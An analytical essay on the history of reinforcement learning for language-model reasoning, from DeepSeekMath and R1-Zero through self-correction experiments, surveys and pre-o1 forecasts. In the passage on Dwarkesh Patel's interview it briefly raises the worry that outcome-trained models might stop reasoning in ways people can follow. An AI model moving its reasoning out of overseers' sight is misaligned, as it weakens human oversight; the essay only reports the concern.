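*DeepSeekMath* reported early evidence that reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy under majority voting but not its coverage (pass@k). The researchers concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent without improving the model's fundamental capabilities.

Fourteen months later, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this across several families of open models, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

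An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes this to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A. The trained model stops solving B because answers to B almost never earn a reward during training. If the base model answered B in groups of eight, the group size Yue and colleagues used in their training runs, 92% of the groups would contain no right answer.

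Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's correct answers, particularly on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it solved less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one sound solution. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing almost never works. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could easily have written them itself. By contrast, a small model distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on its chains of thought beat its own base model at every number of attempts.

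Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had reported the opposite a month earlier. They applied the R1-Zero recipe to ten open base models, with about 8,000 training problems each. The trained version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base however many attempts the models were given, up to 128. Yue and colleagues took many of their trained models from this collection, but they used Qwen and Llama models, not the Mistral one. The share of the Mistral model's answers that showed verification or backtracking rose from almost nothing to about 50%, whereas the larger Qwen models had these habits from the start. Reinforcement learning may widen the range of problems a model can solve when it brings out a missing habit, and mostly help the model solve problems already within its reach more reliably when the habit is already there.

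The debate continued in 2026, when *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argued that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build long solutions that its base model did not have. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time, it succeeds about six times in a million. If training raises that rate to 80% per step, the model succeeds about 11% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but no realistic number of samples from it would have produced the whole solution.

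The ten-step problem gives the model no reward at first, so the model has to learn those steps on easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this its main criticism of the standard method. It proposes a curriculum, similar to the graded inequalities that OpenAI used for its theorem prover in 2022. In October, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question of what reinforcement learning adds as debated. Its subtitle says that reinforcement learning adds "a few decisions the base model would not make".

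Yue and colleagues have the better evidence for short runs on small and medium models. They did not test R1-Zero, which was trained for much longer, and they left open whether more training would change the result. The distinction matters less to someone using a model, because R1-Zero improved on single attempts, so the user does not have to pick a correct answer out of 256 attempts.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

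If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a base model already has, then the choice of base model limits how much it can improve. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave the same training to two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.2. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first, but Qwen rose to about 60% and Llama to about 30%.

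Gandhi and colleagues traced the gap to four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen already had them, especially the first two, and Llama mostly didn't. When they fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30–35%, so extra computation alone was not enough.

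Countdown rewards trial and error more than most tasks do, and the researchers had made their examples with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model from 2024. But they got a similar result by training Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages that contained the same habits. Such pages are rare even in collections of mathematical text. A larger model doesn't automatically make up for that, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama still seldom backtracked.

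### Could it have worked on the open models of 2022?

No one seems to have run the R1-Zero recipe on GPT-J or its contemporaries. The closest model tested in *SimpleRL-Zoo* is the first Mistral 7B, from 2023.

| Base model | GSM8K before and after | MATH (500 problems) before and after | AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 21.2% → 75.0% | 4.2% → 15.8% | 0.2% |
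| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% → 79.2% | 13.6% → 23.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 28.4% → 78.5% | 19.4% → 39.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.2% → 91.7% | 64.6% → 78.2% | 15.6% |

Mistral's gain on GSM8K is very large, but the Mistral 7B in *Math-Shepherd* had already scored higher on both GSM8K and MATH in 2023, before any reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues found that their Mistral's answers also grew longer, but the extra text was incoherent and in several languages, and checking and backtracking stayed rare.

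DeepSeek had similar trouble with its first attempts, which used models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME results did not improve meaningfully, and their longer answers became repetitive. The method began to work with models of 32 billion parameters and more. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's conventionally tuned version.

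DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of its reasoning from them. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B partly addresses this concern. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before o1, so it cannot have learned from o1's output. It could still have learned from earlier models, which a base model from 2022 could hardly have done.

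The open models of 2022 were worse off in nearly every respect. They had trained on a few hundred billion tokens rather than 14.8 trillion, and GPT-J's context window held only 2,048 tokens, far too few for the chains that R1-Zero wrote. At best, they would probably have shown the same results as Mistral, with large gains on grade-school problems but no long, self-correcting chains. Examples of backtracking might have helped, and a program could have generated them for a puzzle like Countdown without a strong model to imitate.

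Google's unreleased Minerva could already solve most MATH problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning would have had many correct solutions to reward. Yet Google DeepMind stopped its published self-training runs on PaLM 2 after two or three rounds.

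## Published results that pointed the other way

The papers that resemble DeepSeek's recipe are easy to pick out now that R1 exists, but a reader in early 2024 met them among hundreds of others. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) covered more than 650 papers, mostly from the previous two years. Half a dozen forerunners of R1 would make up about 1% of such a list, though their share of language research was higher because the survey also covers images, sound and robots. Describing only those few papers makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. Readers at the time also saw a famous argument that language models could not reason at length, an experiment in which the models failed to correct their own mistakes, and a careful comparison in which reinforcement learning gained little.

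### The argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models were a dead end because they are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token after another. Notes on a talk he gave in May 2023, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), record his prediction that such models would have a very short shelf life. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard in March, put the argument in one line. Let e be the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

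$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. With a lower error rate, accuracy still collapses, but at longer lengths. On his slide, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He also advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a learned model of the world, and to use reinforcement learning only to adjust that model or its critic when a plan fails. He gave this advice six months before o1, for which OpenAI used both the kind of model and the kind of training he had advised against.

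The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from one. The last assumption matters most. Suppose that a model on the right track slips with probability e at each step, and that a model off the track finds its way back with probability r. The chance of being on track after n steps is then

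$$P_n=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

If r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If e is 1% and r is 5%, the chance of being correct settles at 83% and is still there after 1,000 steps. Miranda proposes measuring which of the two formulas better describes language models that work with an outside checker, but reports no results. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the same objection without the mathematics, arguing that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise.

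R1-Zero's answers later grew both longer and more accurate over the same training run, which the formula rules out for any fixed e. DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with GPT-4o on 366 competition problems allows a rough estimate of the change in e. According to the formula, GPT-4o's accuracy and average length correspond to a fatal error about once in 500 tokens, and R1's to one in about 18,000. The estimate is rough because it uses average lengths and compares two different models. The formula would be true by definition if e counted only the errors that a model never repairs, but e would then no longer be a fixed consequence of writing one token at a time, and training could lower it.

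LeCun's argument fits later models less well than those of 2023, whose training text seldom showed anyone recovering from a mistake. He repeated the claim in September 2025, after o1's release, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. His objection also covers factual accuracy and control, which cannot be judged from mathematics scores.

Other experts shared this pessimism. On 1 December 2023, Willison (2023) quoted the machine-learning educator Jeremy Howard, who thought nearly everyone, including LeCun and OpenAI's Sam Altman, agreed that current language models were not a path to superintelligence. Howard said the models lacked planning. A reader who agreed with him would probably have looked for a solution in tree search rather than in longer chains of thought.

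### Models that could not correct themselves

In October 2023, an experiment seemed to confirm that models do not recover from their errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again using the review. They allowed up to two rounds of review. Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop. Huang and Chen's team ran it both with and without the key.

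| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
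| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

The last column shows how the answer key inflates the results. A model that reconsiders only its wrong answers can never change a right answer to a wrong one, so on a five-choice test even random guessing would look like self-correction. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong at first. If it had tried two of the four remaining options at random for each of those questions, it would have fixed half of them and scored 87.9%, almost as much as the 89.7% in the table.

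The wording of the request explains some of the harm. By default, Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find problems with their answers, which implies that there are some. They therefore tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. None raised either model above its first score on GSM8K, although GPT-4-Turbo came within half a point. The team tested every model except GPT-3.5 on at most 200 questions, so that half point is a single question. The evidence that reviewing did not help is therefore firmer than the evidence that it harmed the strongest models.

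"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (2023) also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, using nine responses in total. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored higher, at 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

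The choice of test made success especially hard. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, a the share of right answers that a review spoils, and b the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Reviewing helps only if

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,a$$

GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so reviewing its answers would have raised its score only if it corrected wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. For a model that starts at 15.6%, as R1-Zero did on the AIME, review raises the score even if the correction rate is only a fifth of the spoiling rate. Checking helps most on hard problems, and most of the problems in these benchmarks were easy for GPT-4.

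When the reward in reinforcement learning depends on the final answer, a model loses the reward if its review spoils a right answer and earns it if the review repairs a wrong one. Training therefore favours models that keep right answers and correct wrong ones. Using the answer key would be cheating at test time, but it is legitimate during training. "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" (Huang et al., 2023) recommended research on models that learn from external feedback.

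R1-Zero acquired the habit from answer-based rewards alone. *T1*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, taught it more directly. It first fine-tuned open models on synthetic chains of thought that included trial and error and self-verification, then applied reinforcement learning, drawing extra samples to keep the solutions varied. The resulting models did better on hard mathematics when given more computation for answering, without any outside verifier.

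### Reinforcement learning that gained little

In March 2024, Alex Havrilla and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere tested training, rather than prompting, as a way to improve reasoning in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They compared expert iteration, PPO and return-conditioned learning on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Return-conditioned learning labels each step in the training text as good or bad, then prompts the model for good steps at test time.

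Some runs started with a model fine-tuned on the human solutions in GSM8K, and others with a model given only two worked examples.

| Training | One attempt, 7B | One attempt, 13B | Any of 96 attempts, 7B | Any of 96 attempts, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| Human solutions, then PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
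| Human solutions, then return-conditioned learning | 45% | 51% | 73% | 83% |
| Two examples only | 5% | 3% | 22% | 27% |
| Two examples, then expert iteration | 31% | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| Two examples, then PPO | 32% | 41% | 50% | 83% |

In models already trained on human solutions, the simplest method, expert iteration, did best. It raised accuracy by 7 points in the small model and 5 in the larger one, but stopped improving after two rounds. The methods differed by at most 4 points. Adding a learned reward model, or rewards for intermediate steps, made almost no difference to final accuracy.

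Havrilla and colleagues blamed limited exploration, meaning that the models rarely tried solutions unlike those they could already write. The coverage results support this explanation. PPO raised the small model's coverage from 72% to 77%, but a copy with half as much fine-tuning on human solutions had already reached 76% without PPO. PPO also reached its best accuracy after only about 60,000 sampled solutions, which suggests that the models were mostly drawing on what they had already learned. DeepSeek had found a similar limit on coverage in *DeepSeekMath* a month earlier.

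The study called new techniques for richer exploration fundamental to further progress and named Tree of Thoughts and evolutionary algorithms as promising starts. DeepSeek later made progress without either. To train R1-Zero, it sampled about 5.3 million solutions, nearly 90 times as many as PPO had needed in the study, and it used a far stronger base model and allowed much longer answers. The study was right that limited exploration held back small models on grade-school problems, but the solution turned out to be mostly scale.

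Some details did point towards R1. The model with half the fine-tuning gained 7 points from PPO, from 36% to 43%, while the fully fine-tuned one gained only 3. Longer fine-tuning on human solutions left less for reinforcement learning to improve, which fits DeepSeek's decision to skip that stage for R1-Zero. A plain reward for right answers worked about as well as more elaborate ones. Expert iteration also helped the larger model more. Starting from two examples, it raised the small model's coverage from 22% to 45% and the larger one's from 27% to 83%. Part of the increase must have come from learning the format of the task, since both models began with almost no correct first attempts, but Havrilla and colleagues also observed that larger models explored more widely and that wider exploration led to larger gains.

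### What the surveys expected

Surveys show what researchers were studying. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Huang and Chang, and *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting*, by Qiao, Ou and colleagues, both appeared in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. *A Survey of Chain of Thought Reasoning*, by Chu, Chen and colleagues, followed in September 2023, and the survey by Sun and colleagues came out that December.

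| Survey | Future directions | Room for reinforcement learning on chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang | Realistic tasks, better tests, and training data, architectures and objectives that encourage reasoning | None, apart from a paragraph on STaR and a successor |
| Qiao and colleagues | Theory, efficiency, faithfulness, images and other media, generalisation | A few sentences on self-training; reinforcement learning only for side tasks such as choosing examples for a prompt |
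| Chu and colleagues | Faithfulness, images and video, theory | One sentence on STaR and a few on tuning small models, under "distillation", in a 2024 revision |
| Sun and colleagues | Multimodal learning, autonomous agents, alignment of very capable systems | Mainly training on human preferences, with a brief mention of a mathematics model that used step rewards |

None of the four surveys lists rewarding a model's chains of thought for reaching right answers as a research direction. The first two mostly cover prompting. Chu and colleagues identify the field's frontiers as tool use, planning and distillation, which trains small models on the output of large ones. The surveys discuss larger models mainly as a precondition for reasoning, since the 2022 surveys report that reasoning emerges at around 100 billion parameters. Qiao and colleagues doubted that scale alone was the best way forward.

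Huang and Chang came closest to predicting what happened. They argued that prompting can draw out abilities a model already has but cannot take it beyond them, and that real improvement would need training objectives designed for reasoning. Their examples were fine-tuning on chains of thought and the bootstrapping that STaR had introduced. They gave this argument only one paragraph, near the end of the paper, and did not mention reinforcement learning in it.

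*Beyond Accuracy* (2024) lists nine surveys, including these four, so one of the other five may have covered the idea more fully. Surveys also reflect what many people can afford to study. Anyone with access to a model can publish a new prompt, while reinforcement learning on a large model takes a company's budget. The limited coverage in these four surveys is good evidence of what the field was paying attention to, but much weaker evidence of what would work.

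### How much the negative results should have counted

LeCun was wrong to claim that no fix was possible without a redesign. The flaw in his argument was visible at the time, because his formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, which was the point in dispute. The self-correction results were correct for the models tested. GPT-4 did poorly because it had not had the right training, and size was not the problem, since it was among the largest models of its day. An experiment with prompts could not show what such training would do.

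The Llama 2 comparison held for small models but not for larger ones. The same is true of STaR's early plateau. The finding that learned verifiers favor wrong answers when they choose among too many samples still holds.

A failure at small scale should barely change a forecast for very large models if small models were likely to fail either way. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gave reinforcement learning on chains of thought a 30% chance of working in very large models. Suppose also that an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model would fail 90% of the time if the method worked in very large models, and every time if it did not. After a failed experiment, the reader's estimate should fall only from 30% to 28%.

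The positive evidence was also thin. By early 2024, a careful reader had good reason to consider answer-based reinforcement learning a serious candidate, but little reason to rank it above step rewards, tree search, tools or larger models. A long training run on hard problems with a GPT-4-class model would have shown how they compared, but nobody had published one.

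## What outsiders predicted from public papers

Between 2021 and early 2024, several people published forecasts that drew on largely the same papers. Their forecasts are a better test of what was foreseeable than rereading the papers when one already knows about R1. A forecast could be right or wrong about the direction of progress (more computation while answering), the mechanism (reinforcement learning on chains of thought, with rewards for right answers), the timing (September 2024) and the size of the effect (from 12% to 74% on the AIME).

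Predictions about the mechanism have to be judged against R1 and the little that OpenAI's staff have said. In December 2024, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the company's reasoning models as "just" language models trained with reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

### Forecasting a mathematics score

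The forecasts with the clearest numbers concern MATH, the benchmark of competition math problems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose group had created the benchmark, commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind of the best score at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The record was then 6.9%.

| End of June | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
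| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | about 90% |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the score for 2023, and Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024) gives the one for 2024. The last score comes from *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that closed at that figure in January 2025.

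The forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points in the first ten months, but the actual gain was 43. All of it came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecast fell due. Reasoning models don't explain the error, because the record had reached about 90% three months before o1. A group of "superforecasters", people with strong records on general questions, did no better at first. In a 2022 tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They had not accounted for Minerva, whose results came out around their deadline.

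Steinhardt (2022) then made his own forecast for June 2023 in a one-hour exercise with his research group, described in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Scores had been rising by 2.9 points a month, which would take the record from 50.3% to 85.1% in a year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after the first jump, so he assumed 60% of that speed, which gives 71%. Adding up the likely technical improvements also gave 71%. He settled on a median of 73%, partly because Metaculus users were at 74%. The actual score was 69.6%.

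His reasoning about where the gain would come from was less accurate. He expected the largest easy improvement to come from choosing better among sampled answers, and thought a gain of 8 points was plausible. But he doubted that researchers would soon build a good verifier for problems as varied as those in MATH. Ten months later, OpenAI's process reward model beat majority voting by 8.6 points. OpenAI had trained on most of the test problems, so that result did not count towards the forecast, and the official record was the score from majority voting.

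Steinhardt's list did not include reinforcement learning. When he reviewed the forecast in 2023, he suspected that Lightman and colleagues had made their generator better at mathematics when they used self-training to teach it a format. He pointed to a Google study in which similar training had raised a GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. Steinhardt had noticed a probable benefit of self-training in a GPT-4-class model a year before o1, but he used it to explain an old score and did not forecast a new kind of model.

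By July 2022, the median Metaculus forecasts were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025, within about 7 points of the actual scores. Forecasters could evidently predict the score quite well without knowing which methods would produce it.

### Before the rumours

Noam Brown gave the clearest early statement of the direction in a February 2023 interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*. He then worked at Meta, where he had helped build a program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. He observed that companies were scaling up the training of language models while the computation spent on each answer stayed fixed. He said a general way to use more computation per answer would bring "huge, huge gains". The methods that had done this in poker and Go each worked only in their own domain, and he called a general method an open question.

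Brown did not name a method or a date. TubeGraph, a site that hosts podcast summaries, reports that in late 2021 he had put artificial general intelligence more than ten years away because nobody had a general way to scale computation at answer time. Such a summary is weak evidence of what he said, but it fits the interview.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more specific about the method. In June 2023, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*, he said that Google's next model, Gemini, would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, relied on reinforcement learning and tree search. Hassabis was right about reinforcement learning, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o1 didn't use tree search.

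Hassabis's timing was too early, since he was describing a model due within months. According to The Decoder's later article on o3, Google put the idea into practice with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December 2024. AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, matched his description more literally, but only for formal proofs. Hassabis also had access to his laboratory's unpublished work, so his remark is better evidence of what an insider would say in public than of what a reader could infer from published papers.

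Demis Hassabis told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2024 interview that DeepMind was working on adding planning mechanisms like AlphaZero's on top of language models, possibly by chaining lines of reasoning and searching among them. Patel asked how such a system could tell which thoughts to reward, since reasoning has no clear winner as Go does. Hassabis agreed that rewards are harder to specify outside games, but he thought scientific problems usually offer some way to do it. He did not mention the simplest case, a mathematics problem with a known answer.

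In a later question, Patel raised the possibility that additional computation would go into reinforcement learning, with more of the training based on just "did you get the right outcome". He was asking about safety, and worried that a model trained this way might stop thinking in ways people can follow. Of these forecasts from before o1's release, his comes closest to describing o1's apparent training.

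### Exchange rates between training and answering

Two reports from 2023 quantified what Brown had described. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos (2023) estimated how much extra computation at answer time could replace computation in training. For example, drawing many samples and filtering them could replace a tenfold increase in training computation, but would use about 30 times as much computation per answer. Combining techniques might reduce training computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

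The report's rule of thumb, which Epoch AI later quoted in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, was that each technique could reduce either training or inference computation by about a factor of ten if the other increased by somewhat more than a factor of ten. The rule has held up fairly well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compared it with results from newer models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. On GPQA Diamond, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score a larger model reached with 111,300. MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts imply a ratio of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range Villalobos estimated, and 14 is close to the fifteenfold rate Jones measured in Hex. However, the comparison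 counts tokens, and a smaller model usually needs less computation per token.

Villalobos also inferred that laboratories probably had stronger versions of their models that used more computation per answer and cost too much to release. That was a good guess about how laboratories would behave, but OpenAI had also trained o1 to use the extra computation, rather than just giving GPT-4o more of it.

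According to a footnote, the report could not estimate how far chain of thought might extend the exchange between training and inference compute, because a model either used the technique or didn't. The report did not foresee that the length of the chain could vary, as it did in o1. Reinforcement learning also produced a better tradeoff curve, while the report's exchange rate only describes movement along an existing one.

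The report singled out tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programs with tests and formal proofs. For these tasks, a million times as much computation per answer might replace a thousandfold increase in training. It predicted that few economically important tasks would be like this. Programming turned out to be one of the fields where o1 improved most.

In December 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed a wider set of techniques. To compare them, they defined the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without it would need computation C′ to reach the same score. Then

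$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting helped the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so training computation was proportional to size. The prompting therefore helped at least as much as increasing training computation by a factor of 540/62, or about 9.

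| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| OpenAI's verifier, choosing among 100 solutions | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Step labels for a verifier, compared with answer labels | about 8 on a mathematics benchmark | no change |
| Minerva's mathematical training text, with majority voting | more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks | more than 64 times |

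These figures are rough, and most are lower bounds that Davidson and colleagues calculated from other people's experiments. They point out that a large gain on one benchmark doesn't mean a model has improved that much in general.

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" predicted that researchers would keep finding and combining cheap enhancements, and that the benefits would often appear only in large models. It also recommended that safety evaluators leave a margin for abilities that later enhancements might unlock. These points were sound, but they would have been just as true if progress had come from web browsing or better prompts. The paper's summary table lists the ingredients of a reasoning model in separate rows: chain of thought under prompting, verifiers under solution choice, and training a model on its own checked programs under data. The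 paper discusses reinforcement learning mainly as a way to train on human preferences.

Their emphasis on methods that needed little computation was also a poor guide to o1. The fine-tuning they surveyed typically took less than 1% of the original training computation. OpenAI's plot for o1 showed accuracy still rising as the company multiplied the computation for reinforcement learning, and McAleese credited o3's improvement over o1 to scaling up reinforcement learning further.

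### Two readings of Q\*

In late November 2023, press reports described a secret OpenAI project called Q\* that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. Two writers with technical training took the name and the reported ability as clues and went back to the published papers to work out what the project was.

Nathan Lambert, a specialist in training language models on human feedback, published his answer within days. Lambert (2023), in *The Q\*, hypothesis*, took the name to join Q-values, the expected rewards of actions in reinforcement learning, with A\*, a classic search algorithm. His hypothesis had three parts:

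1. A model writes branching trees of reasoning steps, as in Tree of Thoughts.
2. A process reward model scores every step, with AI in place of OpenAI's human labellers. This would explain the "vast computing resources" in the press reports.
3. The language model trains on the scored steps with offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed collection of text instead of fresh samples from the model as it changes.

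Lambert was right that OpenAI would apply reinforcement learning to written reasoning and that this was a smaller advance than many excited observers thought. He also expected reward models to be most useful in training, when most published work had used them only to choose answers. He predicted tree search, scores for each reasoning step and offline training as well, but DeepSeek built R1 without them.

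He had read the relevant papers. His reading list includes Alibaba's study of self-training and DeepMind's 2022 comparison of answer rewards with step rewards, which he recommended as the standard citation for process reward models. Over the previous six months, people in the field had also told him a lot about these models off the record, which may have made his forecast worse.

In *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reviewed chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's two verifier papers and Tree of Thoughts. He noticed that a generator and a verifier resemble AlphaGo's two networks, one of which proposes moves and the other judges positions. His educated guess was that Q\* combined a language model with AlphaGo-style search, and that OpenAI would ideally train the combination with reinforcement learning.

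Lee came very close to predicting how o1 would correct itself. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle about seating wedding guests who disliked one another, and GPT-4 filled three tables sensibly but then could not place the remaining guests. Lee noted that GPT-4 could backtrack by writing more text, as o1 later did in the sample chains that OpenAI published. But he thought this "wouldn't scale well" and proposed a kind of backspace key, with a record of the combinations already tried.

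One of the two obstacles Lee saw was that a model could not practise by itself unless a program could check its solutions, and as late as May 2023 OpenAI was still paying people to check them. But those people were checking the individual steps. Lee explains earlier in the same article that final answers are easy to check because MATH comes with correct ones. He did not consider that rewarding correct final answers might be enough. His survey of DeepMind's work on word problems also leaves out the 2022 paper that tested this.

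The other obstacle, which Lee considered more fundamental, was that people learn from failed attempts while they work on a problem, whereas a trained network stays fixed. He suspected that a truly general reasoner would need a new architecture and that this "might be a while". A long chain of thought partly gets around this, because the failed attempts stay in the text and the model can draw on them. Lee had considered this property of language models and judged it insufficient. He may still be right about a fully general reasoner, but o1 appeared nine months later without any announced change of architecture.

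Much of the public evidence at the time, including researchers' careers, suggested that OpenAI would build a system that searched through possibilities, as AlphaGo had. Lee quotes Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, who said in October 2023 that real creativity requires this kind of search. Brown had joined OpenAI that summer and written that he would try to make the methods behind his game-playing programs general, even if answers became 1,000 times slower and more expensive. Yann LeCun took Brown's hiring as a sign that OpenAI was attempting planning with Q\*.

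### Reconstructing o1 after its release

The release of o1 showed the direction, timing and size of the effect, so outsiders had only the mechanism left to guess. Lambert's *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in September 2024, kept most of his earlier hypothesis. He thought that OpenAI had trained the model with rewards for steps as well as for the final answer. He guessed that, when answering, o1 wrote several candidates for each step, rated them and continued from the best.

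Lambert had three main pieces of evidence. The first was the price of o1-preview, $60 per million output tokens, although he thought the model was probably no larger than GPT-4o. If so, users had to be paying for computation they did not see, such as rejected candidates. The second was OpenAI's plot of accuracy against test-time compute, which suggested that the company could adjust how much compute the model used, and changing the number of candidates would be a natural way to do that. The third was that o1 recovered from its mistakes. Lambert believed that an ordinary language model sticks to its errors, and that correcting them would be extremely hard without something to grade the steps.

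The third argument was a lesson many people had drawn from the failed self-correction experiments of 2023, and it led him to the wrong conclusion. The first argument was weak because a company with the only product of its kind can charge more than its costs. An OpenAI representative had also told developers that o1 was a model and "not a system". Lambert reported this statement and suspected that it was incomplete.

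Academic groups made similar guesses. *OpenR* and *O1 Replication Journey*, two open projects from October 2024, relied on search and on judging individual reasoning steps. *O1 Replication Journey* built trees of reasoning steps, then wrote out a path through each tree, including wrong turns, as one continuous text to train a model on. Some overviews also listed Tree of Thoughts and document retrieval as likely parts.

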